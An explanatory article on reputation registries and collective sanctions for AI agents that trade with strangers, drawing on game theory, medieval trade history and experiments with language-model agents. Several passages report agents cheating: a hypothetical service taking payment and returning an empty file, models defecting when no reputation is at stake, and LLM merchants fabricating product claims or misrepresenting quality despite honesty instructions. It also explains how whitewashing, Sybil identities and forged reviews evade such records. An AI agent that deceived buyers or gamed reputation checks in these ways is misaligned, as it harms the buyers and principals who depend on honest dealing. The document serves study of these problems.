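# Shared records of cheating and collective sanctions among AI agents with cheap identities

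## What do shared records and collective sanctions mean among AI agents?

A shared record of cheating is a collection of reports about past deals that many parties can read before they choose whom to deal with. In a collective sanction, parties who lost nothing themselves refuse to deal with a reported cheater or offer it worse terms. People have long relied on both, as when lenders check credit files or eBay bidders look at sellers' ratings. Both now matter for software because AI agents have begun to buy services from agents they have never dealt with.

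An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that buys, sells or performs tasks for someone without asking for approval of each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop in which the model plans how to advance the task, the surrounding software carries out the chosen action, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next round. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that runs it and gains from what it does.

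Agents already make many purchases, nearly all of them tiny. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol for paying inside an ordinary web request. In total, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent. Buyers and providers are counted by payment address, so the number of people and companies behind them could be much smaller. Anyone can list a service on x402 under any description.

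### A deal that goes wrong

Suppose a small market-research firm runs an agent that must produce a table of shop addresses by evening from a list of ten thousand lines, full of misspellings and duplicates. The agent searches a registry, a shared store of agent identities or records that many parties can read, and finds a service called TidyTables that offers to clean such lists for $2. Neither the firm nor its agent has dealt with TidyTables before. The agent sends the list and signs a payment authorisation. No human takes part, because a signature is enough to settle a purchase on x402. The payment goes through, but TidyTables returns an empty file.

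TidyTables is an identity, which is the name, key or token under which an agent appears in a market. The buyer cannot see the principal behind it, who may hold other identities. If honest cleaning would have cost the principal $1.20 in computing and left a profit of 80 cents, the principal keeps the whole $2 by sending back nothing. Game theorists call this defection, which means taking the gain from a deal while breaking one's own side of it.

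The firm can do little alone. Two dollars will not pay for a lawsuit, or even for ten minutes of an employee's time. Its agent can refuse to hire TidyTables again, but the two might never have met again anyway. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) describes the same problem in early online auctions. People who expect to meet again behave well partly because of what the other side may do next time, an incentive that strangers who deal only once don't have. Any penalty for the principal of TidyTables therefore has to come from other buyers.

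### Four steps from a cheat to a penalty

Other buyers can punish TidyTables only if someone notices the cheating, someone records it, the record reaches later buyers, and those buyers act on it.

An empty file is easy to notice, because the buyer's software can count the lines. If TidyTables had returned ten thousand plausible addresses, a third of them invented, the agent might well have handed the table to the firm as finished work. How easily a buyer can detect bad work depends on the goods. A program can test code within seconds, but legal work, as Reid and colleagues point out, needs assessment by a qualified practitioner. Even when a buyer notices a loss, that doesn't prove the seller cheated, since a crashed server also produces empty files. Reid and colleagues warn that agents in open markets can no longer tell a failure to coordinate from hostile conduct.

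A record is a stored statement by one party about another's conduct in a deal, with or without evidence. Here it might read "paid $2 to TidyTables, received an empty file", with the payment receipt attached. The firm gains nothing by filing it, since the benefit goes to strangers. Resnick and colleagues observed that eBay users had little incentive to fill in the feedback form after a trade, and that unhappy buyers often kept quiet for fear that the seller would rate them badly in return. An agent could file a report after every purchase with almost no effort, yet few do: Ramji and colleagues cite a count of fewer than 4,000 ratings under ERC-8004, a registry standard for agents. The payment itself is recorded on the blockchain, the public ledger that settles it, but that entry shows only that $2 moved and would be the same if the buyer had received a perfect table.

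The report then has to reach the next buyers TidyTables meets, who may be checking different records. Amazon at first let sellers import their eBay ratings, but stopped after eBay objected that the ratings were its property. A seller's bad reputation on one site then no longer followed it to the other. Agent markets can split the same way. The x402 payments alone ran over 16 blockchains, and a buyer that checks only one misses the history on the others.

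Even then, few buyers will read every report. Most will look at a reputation score, a number calculated from many records by a stated rule. eBay subtracted bad ratings from good ones, while Amazon displayed an average, and the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. With forty good reports and one bad one, TidyTables scores 39 by subtraction and 98% by share of good reports. A newcomer with five good reports and no bad ones scores 5 and 100%. Whatever the score, buyers must still act on it by turning TidyTables away, even when it is the cheapest on the list. When buyers who lost nothing to TidyTables do this, they impose a collective sanction.

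All four steps have to work for an act of cheating to lead a given later buyer to refuse. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, this happens only about 41% of the time.

### Whitewashing, Sybil identities and forged records

Resnick and colleagues' first requirement, ahead of collecting and using feedback, is that the parties be long-lived, so that they expect to deal with each other again. Refusing to deal with TidyTables hurts its principal only if the principal still needs that name later.

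The principal can escape the bad report by whitewashing, which means replacing the reported identity with a new one. It drops the name TidyTables and lists the same service the next morning as CleanRows, which has no bad reports against it. The old report is still true and still in the registry, but it describes a name that nobody uses any more. Whitewashing is profitable whenever identities are cheap, meaning that a new one costs far less than the gain from cheating. Here the gain is the $1.20 of computing that the principal saved.

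Sybil identities are several identities that look independent although one party controls them all. (The term comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman with several personalities.) The principal of TidyTables could register thirty buyers, let each of them hire TidyTables, and have each report that the deal went well. The money would move only between the principal's own wallets, so the principal would pay only the transaction fees. The next real buyer would see thirty-one customers, thirty of them satisfied.

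A forged record is a false report that either praises an accomplice or accuses an honest agent. Forging one requires no extra identities. Resnick and colleagues described sellers who might agree to rate one another well, and parties who might threaten to post bad feedback unrelated to actual performance. In the example, a genuine customer of an honest rival could receive a clean table and falsely report an empty file.

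Cheaters can combine these methods, most obviously by having Sybil identities file forged praise, but a defence against one method may not stop another. If a registry could check every report against the facts of the deal, it would end forgery, but TidyTables could still return as CleanRows, and its thirty house customers could still truthfully report that they had received their tables. A registry that allowed each principal a single identity for life would prevent both whitewashing and Sybil identities, but the rival's genuine customer could still lie.

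### What is different about AI agents

These tricks are older than AI agents. Twenty-six years ago, Resnick and colleagues noted that users of many sites could erase their past feedback by registering again under a new pseudonym. Reid and colleagues compare Sybil identities to a team of outsourced workers who write fake product reviews. Such a team has to be paid and managed, which limited the practice somewhat. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) attributes the change to automation, since software can now create, operate and coordinate the identities, whether to replace an agent after misconduct or to run many at once.

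A principal can start a thousand running instances from one specification, each with its own context and each behaving as a distinct entity. The thirty satisfied customers of TidyTables could all be copies of one program, and a language model can easily word each of their reports differently.

A principal can put the same software behind a new name, which is called whitewashing. It can also keep a well-regarded name and put different software behind it, so buyers would trust a record that another program earned. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), earlier methods for computing reputation assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address replaced code or agents that change over time.

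An employee who cheats customers can lose a job or end up in court. Reid and colleagues write that agents have transient identities and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. A boycott of TidyTables therefore deters cheating only to the extent that its principal bears the loss of income and acts differently as a result.

This makes counts of agents hard to interpret. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that blockchain-based AI markets held more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. Many such identities are registered in bulk. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that 2.6% of registration transactions on Ethereum created 48.3% of the agents registered there.

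### Moltbook and the supply of names

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, shows how far the number of identities can exceed the number of principals. It had a reputation score, called karma, though it was not a market for services. Within days it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone could read the site's database, including its table of owners. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports roughly 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so a simple loop could add millions of agents. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

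One person may have registered most of the 1.5 million agents behind the average of 88 per owner. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he had told his own agent to register a million users. If that million is part of the 1.5 million, the other owners had about 29 agents each. Even 29 may be too high, because the total may include agents that nobody ever verified. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), registration took one web request without any login, and a human verified the agent only afterwards, by email and a post on X. The figure of 17,000 owners is also uncertain, since it counts accounts and one person can open several.

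Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that far fewer agents were active on the site. Over fourteen days, 55,932 agents posted or commented, and four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments. The number of registered agents the site claimed kept growing, and was about 2.8 million when Meta acquired Moltbook. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* contrasts that figure with two independent studies that found many fewer active agents.

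Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million accounts in minutes. For anyone designing a shared record, that figure matters more than the ratio. Moltbook was an extreme case because it was new and had hardly any safeguards, and even a small fee per name would have made his test expensive. But where names are free, a score that gives each name equal weight measures little more than how long someone ran a script to register them.

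The open database was a separate weakness. Wiz could edit existing posts on the site, and warned that the exposure also put the site's votes and karma scores in doubt. Someone who can edit the records directly can falsify them without taking a new name, inventing a crowd of customers or filing a false report.

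## How can a shared record make cheating unprofitable?

A shared record makes cheating unprofitable when the business a cheater later loses is worth more than the gain from cheating. To work out how much business must be at stake, suppose for now that every principal has a single permanent identity, so nobody can escape a bad record by taking a new name.

### The deterrence condition

Each round is one opportunity to trade. Let g be the one-time gain from cheating instead of dealing honestly, and let L be the profit the cheater misses in each later round because others refuse to deal with it. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar in the next round is worth now. It is below 1 partly because people prefer money sooner and partly because the business may end before the next round. The second reason matters more when rounds are minutes apart.

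A loss of L in the next round is worth d·L today, the same loss one round later is worth d²·L, and so on. The sum L·(d + d² + d³ + …) equals L·d/(1−d), so cheating does not pay if

g ≤ L·d/(1−d).

With g = 3, L = 1 and d = 0.9, the future loss is 0.9/0.1 = 9, three times the gain from cheating, so the principal does better by staying honest. At d = 0.75 the future loss is 3, equal to the gain, and at any lower d the principal does better by cheating.

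For the principal of TidyTables, g is $1.20 and L is the 80 cents of profit on an honest job. If every later buyer refused TidyTables, the future loss would be $7.20 at a discount factor of 0.9. If only 41% refuse, as in the earlier example, the expected loss is about $2.95. That is still more than $1.20, so even a patchy record can deter cheating.

Thin profits are a bigger problem. If competitors push the price of a cleaned list down to $1.21, an honest job earns one cent. Losing every later job then costs the seller 9 cents in total, while the gain from cheating is still $1.20. Exclusion deters only sellers who would lose more in later honest profits than they would gain by cheating.

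The condition does not depend on the number of traders. Wolitzky's survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), points out that large groups need no more patience than small ones if everyone sees what everyone does. In a large market, no trader sees what all the others do.

### Why strangers need information to travel

When the same two parties trade repeatedly, the victim can punish a cheater. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, prove that third parties can punish cheaters instead. In each round of their game, traders meet in pairs, and each trader either deals honestly or cheats. Everyone follows the rule of cheating a partner who broke the rule in the previous round and dealing honestly with anyone else. A cheater's next partner therefore punishes them, whoever that partner is. If traders are patient enough, this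 rule keeps trade honest even when no pair ever meets twice.

Milgrom and colleagues then consider traders who have no shared information. Two endless lines of traders move in opposite directions, so each trader meets a new partner every round and knows only about its own past deals. Because a trader's behavior can't affect how later partners treat it, every trader cheats at every opportunity, however patient it is.

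*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a little information can restore honest trade. In its model, each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes by a fixed rule according to what the agent does. With these labels, a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members, provided they are patient enough. A trader does not need to know a partner's history, because it can use the label to decide how to act.

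Kandori also found that traders can cooperate without labels, but by a much cruder method. Each trader deals honestly until someone cheats it, and from then on cheats everyone. One act of cheating therefore spreads from the victim to the victim's next partner and onwards, until it reaches the original cheater. The threat of this collapse keeps traders honest if the cheating would come back to them soon enough.

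In a large market, this method may not make cheating unprofitable. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the number of infected traders doubles every round and that the cheater feels the loss only once most traders are infected. Among 1,000 traders, that takes about ten rounds. With L = 1 and d = 0.9, the losses from the tenth round onwards are worth about 3.5 today, barely more than a gain of 3. Among a million traders, it takes about twenty rounds, and the losses are worth only 1.2. Even these figures overstate the deterrent, since the cheater can go on cheating uninfected partners in the meantime.

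Contagion also punishes the innocent, and one accident can set it off. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that players can limit the damage by using a public random signal to decide when everyone starts cooperating again. If the signal occasionally triggers a restart, each collapse is temporary, and cooperation survives small amounts of noise with little loss. But the result holds for a group of fixed size as errors become very rare. If the group grows while the error rate stays the same, there is nearly always a new accident somewhere.

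Traders who always cheat do more damage than accidents. Wolitzky describes work with Takuo Sugaya in which each trader has a small, fixed chance of being a committed cheater. As an anonymous population grows, honest trade then disappears almost entirely, however patient the other traders are. With so many cheaters, one more makes hardly any difference to how the crowd behaves, so an honest trader loses almost nothing by joining them. Recognising partners does not help much if each pair meets too rarely. But if partners can tell each other what they know about everyone else, cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions. A registry lets traders share this information on a large scale.

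Experiments with people suggest that contagion describes group behavior poorly. Camera and Casari found that cooperation could last even in anonymous groups, but that participants mostly punished selectively. Some ways of monitoring and punishing others increased cooperation considerably.

### A judge who sells information

A record is useful only if people pay to consult it, report to it and act on it. Milgrom and colleagues designed a system in which each of them has a selfish reason to do so. They took their inspiration from the law merchant, the commercial law of medieval Europe, and from the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant cities traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A private judge keeps the records but has no power to seize goods or imprison anyone. Each deal follows the same steps:

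1. Before dealing, each trader may pay the judge a fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two traders make their deal, and each acts honestly or cheats.
3. A trader whose partner cheated may complain to the judge, at some cost, but only if that trader paid for the query beforehand.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheater to pay compensation.
5. The cheater pays or refuses.
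6. If the cheater refuses, the judge enters the unpaid judgment in a permanent record.

Traders pay for a query because it gives them the right to complain. Each trader learns whether the other paid for one, and a trader who did not is easy to cheat. A victim has a reason to complain because the compensation is larger than the cost of complaining. The cheater has a reason to pay because an unpaid judgment would end its trade with everyone who consults the judge. A trader who expects to pay compensation has no reason to cheat, as long as the compensation is at least as large as the gain from cheating.

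The judge therefore has to set compensation within limits. If the profit from an honest deal is 1 and the query fee is Q, staying in the market is worth (1−Q)·d/(1−d), which is the earlier formula with L = 1−Q. If compensation costs the cheater more than this, the cheater will leave the market instead of paying. If it costs less than the gain from cheating, the cheater will cheat and pay. Compensation must also cover the victim's cost of complaining, or the victim will not complain.

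One example shows the limits of the system. If an honest deal earns 1, cheating earns 7, a gain of 6. A query costs 1/3, a complaint costs 3, and half of anything the cheater pays is lost before it reaches the victim. With d = 0.9, staying in the market is worth 9 times the 2/3 left from each deal after the query fee, or 6. The cheater will therefore pay up to 6 to stay, which just cancels the gain. The victim receives 3, just enough to cover the complaint. Honest trade survives, but any increase in the query fee or the gain from cheating would end it.

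When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody complains, and the query fee is the only running cost. The judge does not have to publish anyone's full history, because a trader only needs to know whether a partner has an unpaid judgment.

Compensation would give victims in agent markets a reason to report, but the judge would have to be very cheap. On a typical x402 payment of one cent, a seller with TidyTables' 40% profit margin earns 0.4 cents. If d = 0.9, staying in the market is worth at most 3.6 cents to that seller, so it would never pay more than that in compensation, and no buyer would spend more than that on a complaint. A seller with d = 0.99, who expects about a hundred further sales, would pay up to 40 cents. Forty cents might cover an automatic check for an empty file, but probably not an expert's opinion on ten thousand addresses. Milgrom and colleagues assume that the judge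 always finds out who cheated.

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment unless an honest trader pays a bribe. This threat can be unprofitable, because traders who expect one bribe to lead to further demands refuse to pay and stop buying queries, which costs the judge fees. Milgrom and colleagues thought the most difficult kind of corruption to deter was probably a judge taking money from a real cheater to hide a real judgment, and they left that problem unsolved.

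### Did medieval traders really work this way?

The theory does not depend on its historical examples, but people often cite them as proof that records and boycotts can support trade without courts. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, argue that the fairs do not prove this. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of public courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed wardens for the fairs, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use town and church courts.

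Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Merchants at the Champagne fairs did not have to query a judge before each deal, because the organisers controlled who could enter. Exclusion mattered, but the organisers backed it with the power to jail anyone they caught cheating.

The economic historian Avner Greif gave another example, the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant often had to entrust goods to an agent in a distant port, who could steal part of the proceeds. According to Greif, the merchants reported misconduct in their letters, and all of them refused to employ an agent who had cheated any one of them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* cites these arrangements as a prominent example of a community enforcing cooperation.

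Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this case too, arguing in a separate article that the surviving letters do not show a coalition that boycotted cheats, and that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements. Greif rejected their reading. Even if he is right, the Maghribis are a weak precedent for a market of strangers, because they were a fairly close community whose members wrote to each other regularly.

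### Who pays for a refusal?

A buyer who refuses to use TidyTables may lose money. If TidyTables charges $2 and the next cheapest service charges $2.30, refusing costs the buyer 30 cents, while most of the benefit goes to other buyers, who then meet fewer cheaters. A principal could instruct its agent to refuse every recorded cheater whatever the price, but it would save 30 cents each time without that instruction.

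In the system with a judge, traders have good reason to avoid anyone with an unpaid judgment, because that person has no good name left to protect and will cheat again. Traders have less reason to punish a cheater who is likely to behave well next time. Milgrom and colleagues' rule for traders without a judge deals with this by penalising anyone who fails to punish a cheater. Camera (2024) found that cyclical community sanctions deter cheating less than permanent ones but give people a stronger incentive to carry out the punishment.

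Penalising agents that fail to punish cheaters requires a record that distinguishes a justified refusal from a defection. Image scoring, the simplest scoring rule, does not make this distinction. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rule gives a good mark for cooperating and a bad mark for defecting, whoever the partner was. An agent that refuses to help a known cheater therefore gets the same bad mark as one that lets down an honest partner. Rules based on standing also take the partner's reputation into account, so an agent can refuse to help a cheater without damaging its own reputation.

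Wolitzky shows that cooperation can break down if the record shows only what each agent did, and not what its partner did. Suppose an agent gains 3 by cheating an honest partner and loses 2 by cooperating with a cheater. Under such a record, defecting brings the same penalty whether the partner is honest or a cheater. That penalty must be at least 3, or agents will cheat honest partners. It must also be at most 2, or agents will keep cooperating with cheaters to protect their own records. No penalty meets both requirements, so the only stable outcome is that everyone defects, where "stable" means that each agent would do strictly worse by changing its behaviour alone. If agents are patient, a record of what both sides did in each deal is enough to sustain cooperation.

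A market can often avoid the problem because a buyer can punish a cheater by walking away before paying. Wolitzky notes that a record of each agent's own conduct is then enough in many games. A buyer who expects good work has no reason to walk away, so the record does not need to show why a buyer did. A registry that lists only broken deals does not penalize agents for refusing to deal with cheaters. A score that also counted declined orders against an agent would bring the problem back.

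### Mistaken records and forgiveness

Suppose an honest agent's server crashes during a job, and the buyer reports the agent for cheating. Under image scoring, a second agent that refuses to deal with the first gets a bad mark, a third that refuses the second gets one too, and bad marks keep spreading to agents that did nothing wrong. Under a standing rule, only the first agent gets a bad mark, as long as everyone reads the same record. An observer who checks another registry, where the first agent has no bad mark, will treat the second agent's refusal as a defection, and bad marks will start to spread again.

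Wei and colleagues studied how mistakes affect cooperation in groups of three, where each member decides whether to pay into a common pool. Mistaken bad marks did much more harm than mistaken good ones. With fewer mistaken bad marks, many more rules reached the highest level of cooperation. Reducing mistaken good marks mostly added rules under which cooperation stayed low.

Of the 128 most successful combinations of rule and behaviour, 12 left groups unable to recover from a bad start. If too few members had good reputations to begin with, almost everyone ended up with a bad one and hardly anyone contributed. In these cases, a member with a bad reputation found it hard to earn a good one back when good reputations were rare. Dealings between two parties do not have this problem, because an occasional mistaken good mark is enough to start a recovery.

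Permanent exclusion makes mistakes especially harmful. If 1% of honest deals lead to a false report and one report means a lifelong ban, about 63% of honest sellers will be banned within a hundred deals.

Deterrence rarely needs a lifelong ban. In the example with g = 3, L = 1 and d = 0.9, a cheater excluded for four rounds loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 3.1, which is just more than the gain from cheating. An honest agent who is falsely reported also loses 3.1, instead of the 9 it would lose under a lifelong ban. Bans must be longer when the record is unreliable. If only 41% of later buyers refuse the cheater, the ban must last sixteen rounds to have the same effect.

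A ban can also end when the cheater makes amends, as when a trader pays the judge's award. In one model Wolitzky describes, a cheater regains its place by cooperating for a round while everyone else gives nothing in return. This arrangement supports as much cooperation as permanently ending cooperation after a single offence.

Temporary bans can also fail if lenders know exactly when each borrower defaulted, as V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas found in a model of lending. Suppose lenders can see the date of every default in the last four rounds. A borrower whose default is about to drop off the record will soon look like any other borrower with a clean record, so lenders see no reason to wait and they lend a round early. The ban now lasts three rounds in practice, and the same reasoning shortens it to two, then one, then none. Bhaskar and Thomas's remedy is to show lenders only whether a borrower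 defaulted at some point in the last four rounds. Lenders then cannot tell whose ban is about to end, and the full ban holds.

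## Do language-model agents cooperate more when records are shared?

In most experiments, language-model agents cheat much less when they can read reports about each other. The theory did not guarantee this, because it assumes traders who calculate what they would lose from a bad record. A language model does whatever its training and instructions make likely, which may not match that calculation.

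### A donation game with public gossip

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested eight models in a repeated donation game. In each round, two agents meet at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gets 5, or give nothing. Agents alternate roles, and no pair meets twice. A recipient can therefore never repay a donor or retaliate, so a selfish donor has a reason to give only if other agents will hear about it.

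Agents learn about each other's past behavior through gossip. After each round, the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes a public message about the donor. Every message goes into a permanent log, which later donors read before deciding. Each agent is prompted to be self-interested, rational and far-sighted. A comparison group plays the same game without gossip.

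Nine agents form 36 pairs, so a 36-round game gives each agent four turns as donor and four as recipient. Each agent earns 4 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 16 units if everyone gives, and nothing if nobody does.

Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain giving if the discount factor d is at least c/b, where c is the cost to the donor and b the benefit to the recipient. A donor who gives loses c now, receives b in the next round, loses c in the one after, and so on, for a total of −c + d·b − d²·c + … = (d·b − c)/(1 − d²). A donor who refuses gets a bad report and receives nothing from then on. Giving is therefore worthwhile if d·b ≥ c, which here means d ≥ 0.2. The main experiments use d = 0.99.

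A known last round removes this incentive. Nobody has a reason to give in that round, so good behaviour in the round before earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even when gossip works and the game has no end, it is also stable for everyone to refuse, so we can't predict from the theory which outcome the models will reach.

One rule in the proof has donors refuse anyone with a bad report. It has the same weakness as image scoring, because a donor who justifiably refuses someone also gets a bad report. A harsher rule, under which everybody stops giving after the first reported refusal, avoids this problem. A careful reader of the log can also avoid it by checking whether the recipient who complained about a refusal was a known cheater.

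### Which models cooperate?

Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave anything. With gossip, the average rate of giving across the eight rose from about 6% to 86%. The table shows the percentage of donor turns in which agents gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, last round known | Gossip, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
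| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini behave almost exactly as the theory predicts, giving only when a good reputation will benefit them. GPT-4o mini gives more when agents can gossip, but it gives just as readily when giving loses money. It may be responding more to talk of praise and blame than to the consequences.

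Piedrahita and colleagues reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) that reasoning models tend to free-ride in games where everyone can contribute to a common pool. Zhu and colleagues argue that such models are more sensitive to incentives, not less cooperative in general. Their data support this well for DeepSeek and o4-mini, but less well for Kimi-K2, which they also class as a reasoning model, because it gave about half the time at d = 0.1. Results for some models also varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 24 percentage points for Qwen.

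If stronger models follow the same pattern, they will cheat unless the registry works. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may behave differently.

### What the prompt contributes

The game "without end" also stopped after 36 rounds. The two versions differed in what the prompt told the agents about the game's length, and that difference took DeepSeek in thinking mode from 100% to zero. If an agent knows that its principal plans to drop the agent's name next week, it is in much the same position as a player who knows which round is last.

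Earlier work had used games with a fixed end. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes studied donation games in which strategies could spread from one generation of agents to the next. According to Zhu and colleagues, cooperation emerged there but depended on favourable starting conditions, and the study covered few models. Self-interest alone can't sustain giving in a game with a fixed end, so the cooperation probably had another source, such as habits the models had picked up from human writing.

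Zhu and colleagues say that their prompts set a selfish goal and do not instruct agents to cooperate or pay attention to reputation. But in the gossip condition, donors read in the prompt that the recipient's message will stay permanently in a log visible to all future agents, who may act on it. The donors therefore have little need to work out for themselves that reputation matters.

In the main tests, the models were also told how to check whether departing once from a strategy would benefit them. Without that explanation, DeepSeek in thinking mode still always gave. Among the weaker models, Gemini's rate of giving rose from 60% to 91%, while Llama's fell from 94% to 58% and Kimi's from 73% to 46%.

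The form of the record also mattered. In one test, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0. When agents weren't told what the numbers meant, o4-mini's rate of giving fell to 20% and Kimi's to 3%. When the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, o4-mini gave 99% of the time and Kimi 56%. In one explanation, o4-mini wrote that signals with no agreed meaning could not enforce anything. A registry that publishes only a score may have the same problem unless agents are told how buyers will use it.

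### Shared reports or private memory?

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave agents both gossip and a private memory of each other. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents played three games, five times each. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each chose to cooperate or defect. Each got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. In the second game, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving scheme. In the third, an investor could fund a trustee who had promised to share the proceeds. The money doubled, and the trustee could then break the promise.

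Their system, RepuNet, has no formula for reputation. It works in four steps:

1. After each encounter, the model writes a note about its partner, in words and with a score from −1 to 1, based on its previous note and what just happened. It also updates a note about its own standing.
2. If the agent is pleased or displeased with its partner, it may tell a third agent.
3. A listener rewrites its own note about the agent in question.
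4. After an update, the model answers yes or no to whether it wants to stay connected to that agent for future encounters.

An agent that cheats therefore loses partners as others cut their links to it. The percentages below show how often agents cooperated, joined the scheme or completed an investment successfully in the last five rounds.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
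|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and gossip | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Notes only | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip only | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Sharing information accounts for little of this result, which Ren and colleagues rightly present as a success for reputation systems. Gossip added only two to four points once agents kept notes on their own encounters. When twenty agents can choose to meet again, each agent's own memory covers most of what it needs to know. Strangers who deal once have no such memory, so the donation game is a better guide to a market like x402.

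Ren and colleagues also gave some agents profiles that favored collective welfare and others profiles that favored their own gain. This does not readily explain the gap between the conditions, since the control agents had profiles too and differed mainly in lacking the reputation system. The experiment leaves open whether RepuNet could start cooperation among agents who were all selfish.

Baseline cooperation rates are hard to compare across experiments, so each experiment is mostly evidence about the differences between its own conditions. GPT-4o mini cooperated 91% of the time in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Zhu and colleagues ran with five agents and no gossip, but only 9% of the time in Ren and colleagues' version without RepuNet. Defecting against a cooperator gained an agent 1 unit in the first game and 2 in the second. The prompts also differed, and Ren and colleagues measured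 only the final rounds, after cooperation had collapsed.

Agents in RepuNet could choose whether to gossip. An automatic sentiment classifier rated about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game as positive. Agents praised more readily than they complained, which is a problem for a record of cheating. In Zhu and colleagues' game, the rules required recipients to send a message after every round.

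### Buyers and sellers

Zhu and colleagues also ran a small market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller chooses high or low quality, and a buyer chooses a customised product for 3, a standard one for 1, or nothing. High quality costs the seller 1, and low quality costs nothing. The first number in each cell is the seller's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

| | Buyer chooses customised | Buyer chooses standard |
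|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A seller earns 1 more by supplying low quality, whatever the buyer chooses. When buyers could publish reviews, the share of high-quality products rose from 11% to 99% with DeepSeek in thinking mode, from 26% to 99% with Kimi and from zero to 80% with Llama. With o4-mini it barely changed, from 82% to 83%. GPT-4o mini reached only 13%, although it gave almost every time in the donation game, so a model's generosity in one game is evidently a poor predictor of its honesty in another.

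Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, got a less encouraging result in a market where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers choose a product's true quality and its advertised quality, which sets the price. Buyers discover the true quality after paying and leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sellers misrepresented quality when ratings were the only check on them, and did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit they would lose if the claim was successfully challenged. One weakness of the ratings was that they appeared only after a set number of rounds, so a seller could keep cheating in the meantime.

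In both markets, a buyer learns the true quality after the sale. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied claims that a platform cannot check, such as "organic" or "clinically tested". In each round, a language-model merchant sees some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then writes its own listing. Under competitive pressure, models fabricated claims at rates of 63% to 80%, despite instructions to be honest.

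The platform sees only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues' rule lowers a merchant's reputation by

k·(1 + λr)·max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r the merchant's current reputation between 0 and 1, and k the overall severity. The threshold τ forgives the complaints that an honest merchant would receive anyway. The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for well-regarded merchants, because buyers examine their claims less closely and complain less often when misled. In the experiments, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. A complaint rate of 7% therefore cost nothing, while a rate of 17.5% cost 0.10k at the lowest reputation and 0.46k at the highest.

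A lower reputation brings fewer sales, which protects buyers even if the merchant keeps lying. To test whether this penalty also reduces lying, Yang and colleagues compared merchants who faced it with merchants whose reputation stayed high whatever they wrote. The penalty changed behaviour when combined with a short note, shown only after a merchant's score had fallen, that prompted the merchant to reconsider what might have reduced its reputation and sales. Merchants who lost sales fabricated much less, while those who faced no penalty kept fabricating. A placebo note with the same timing did not have this effect.

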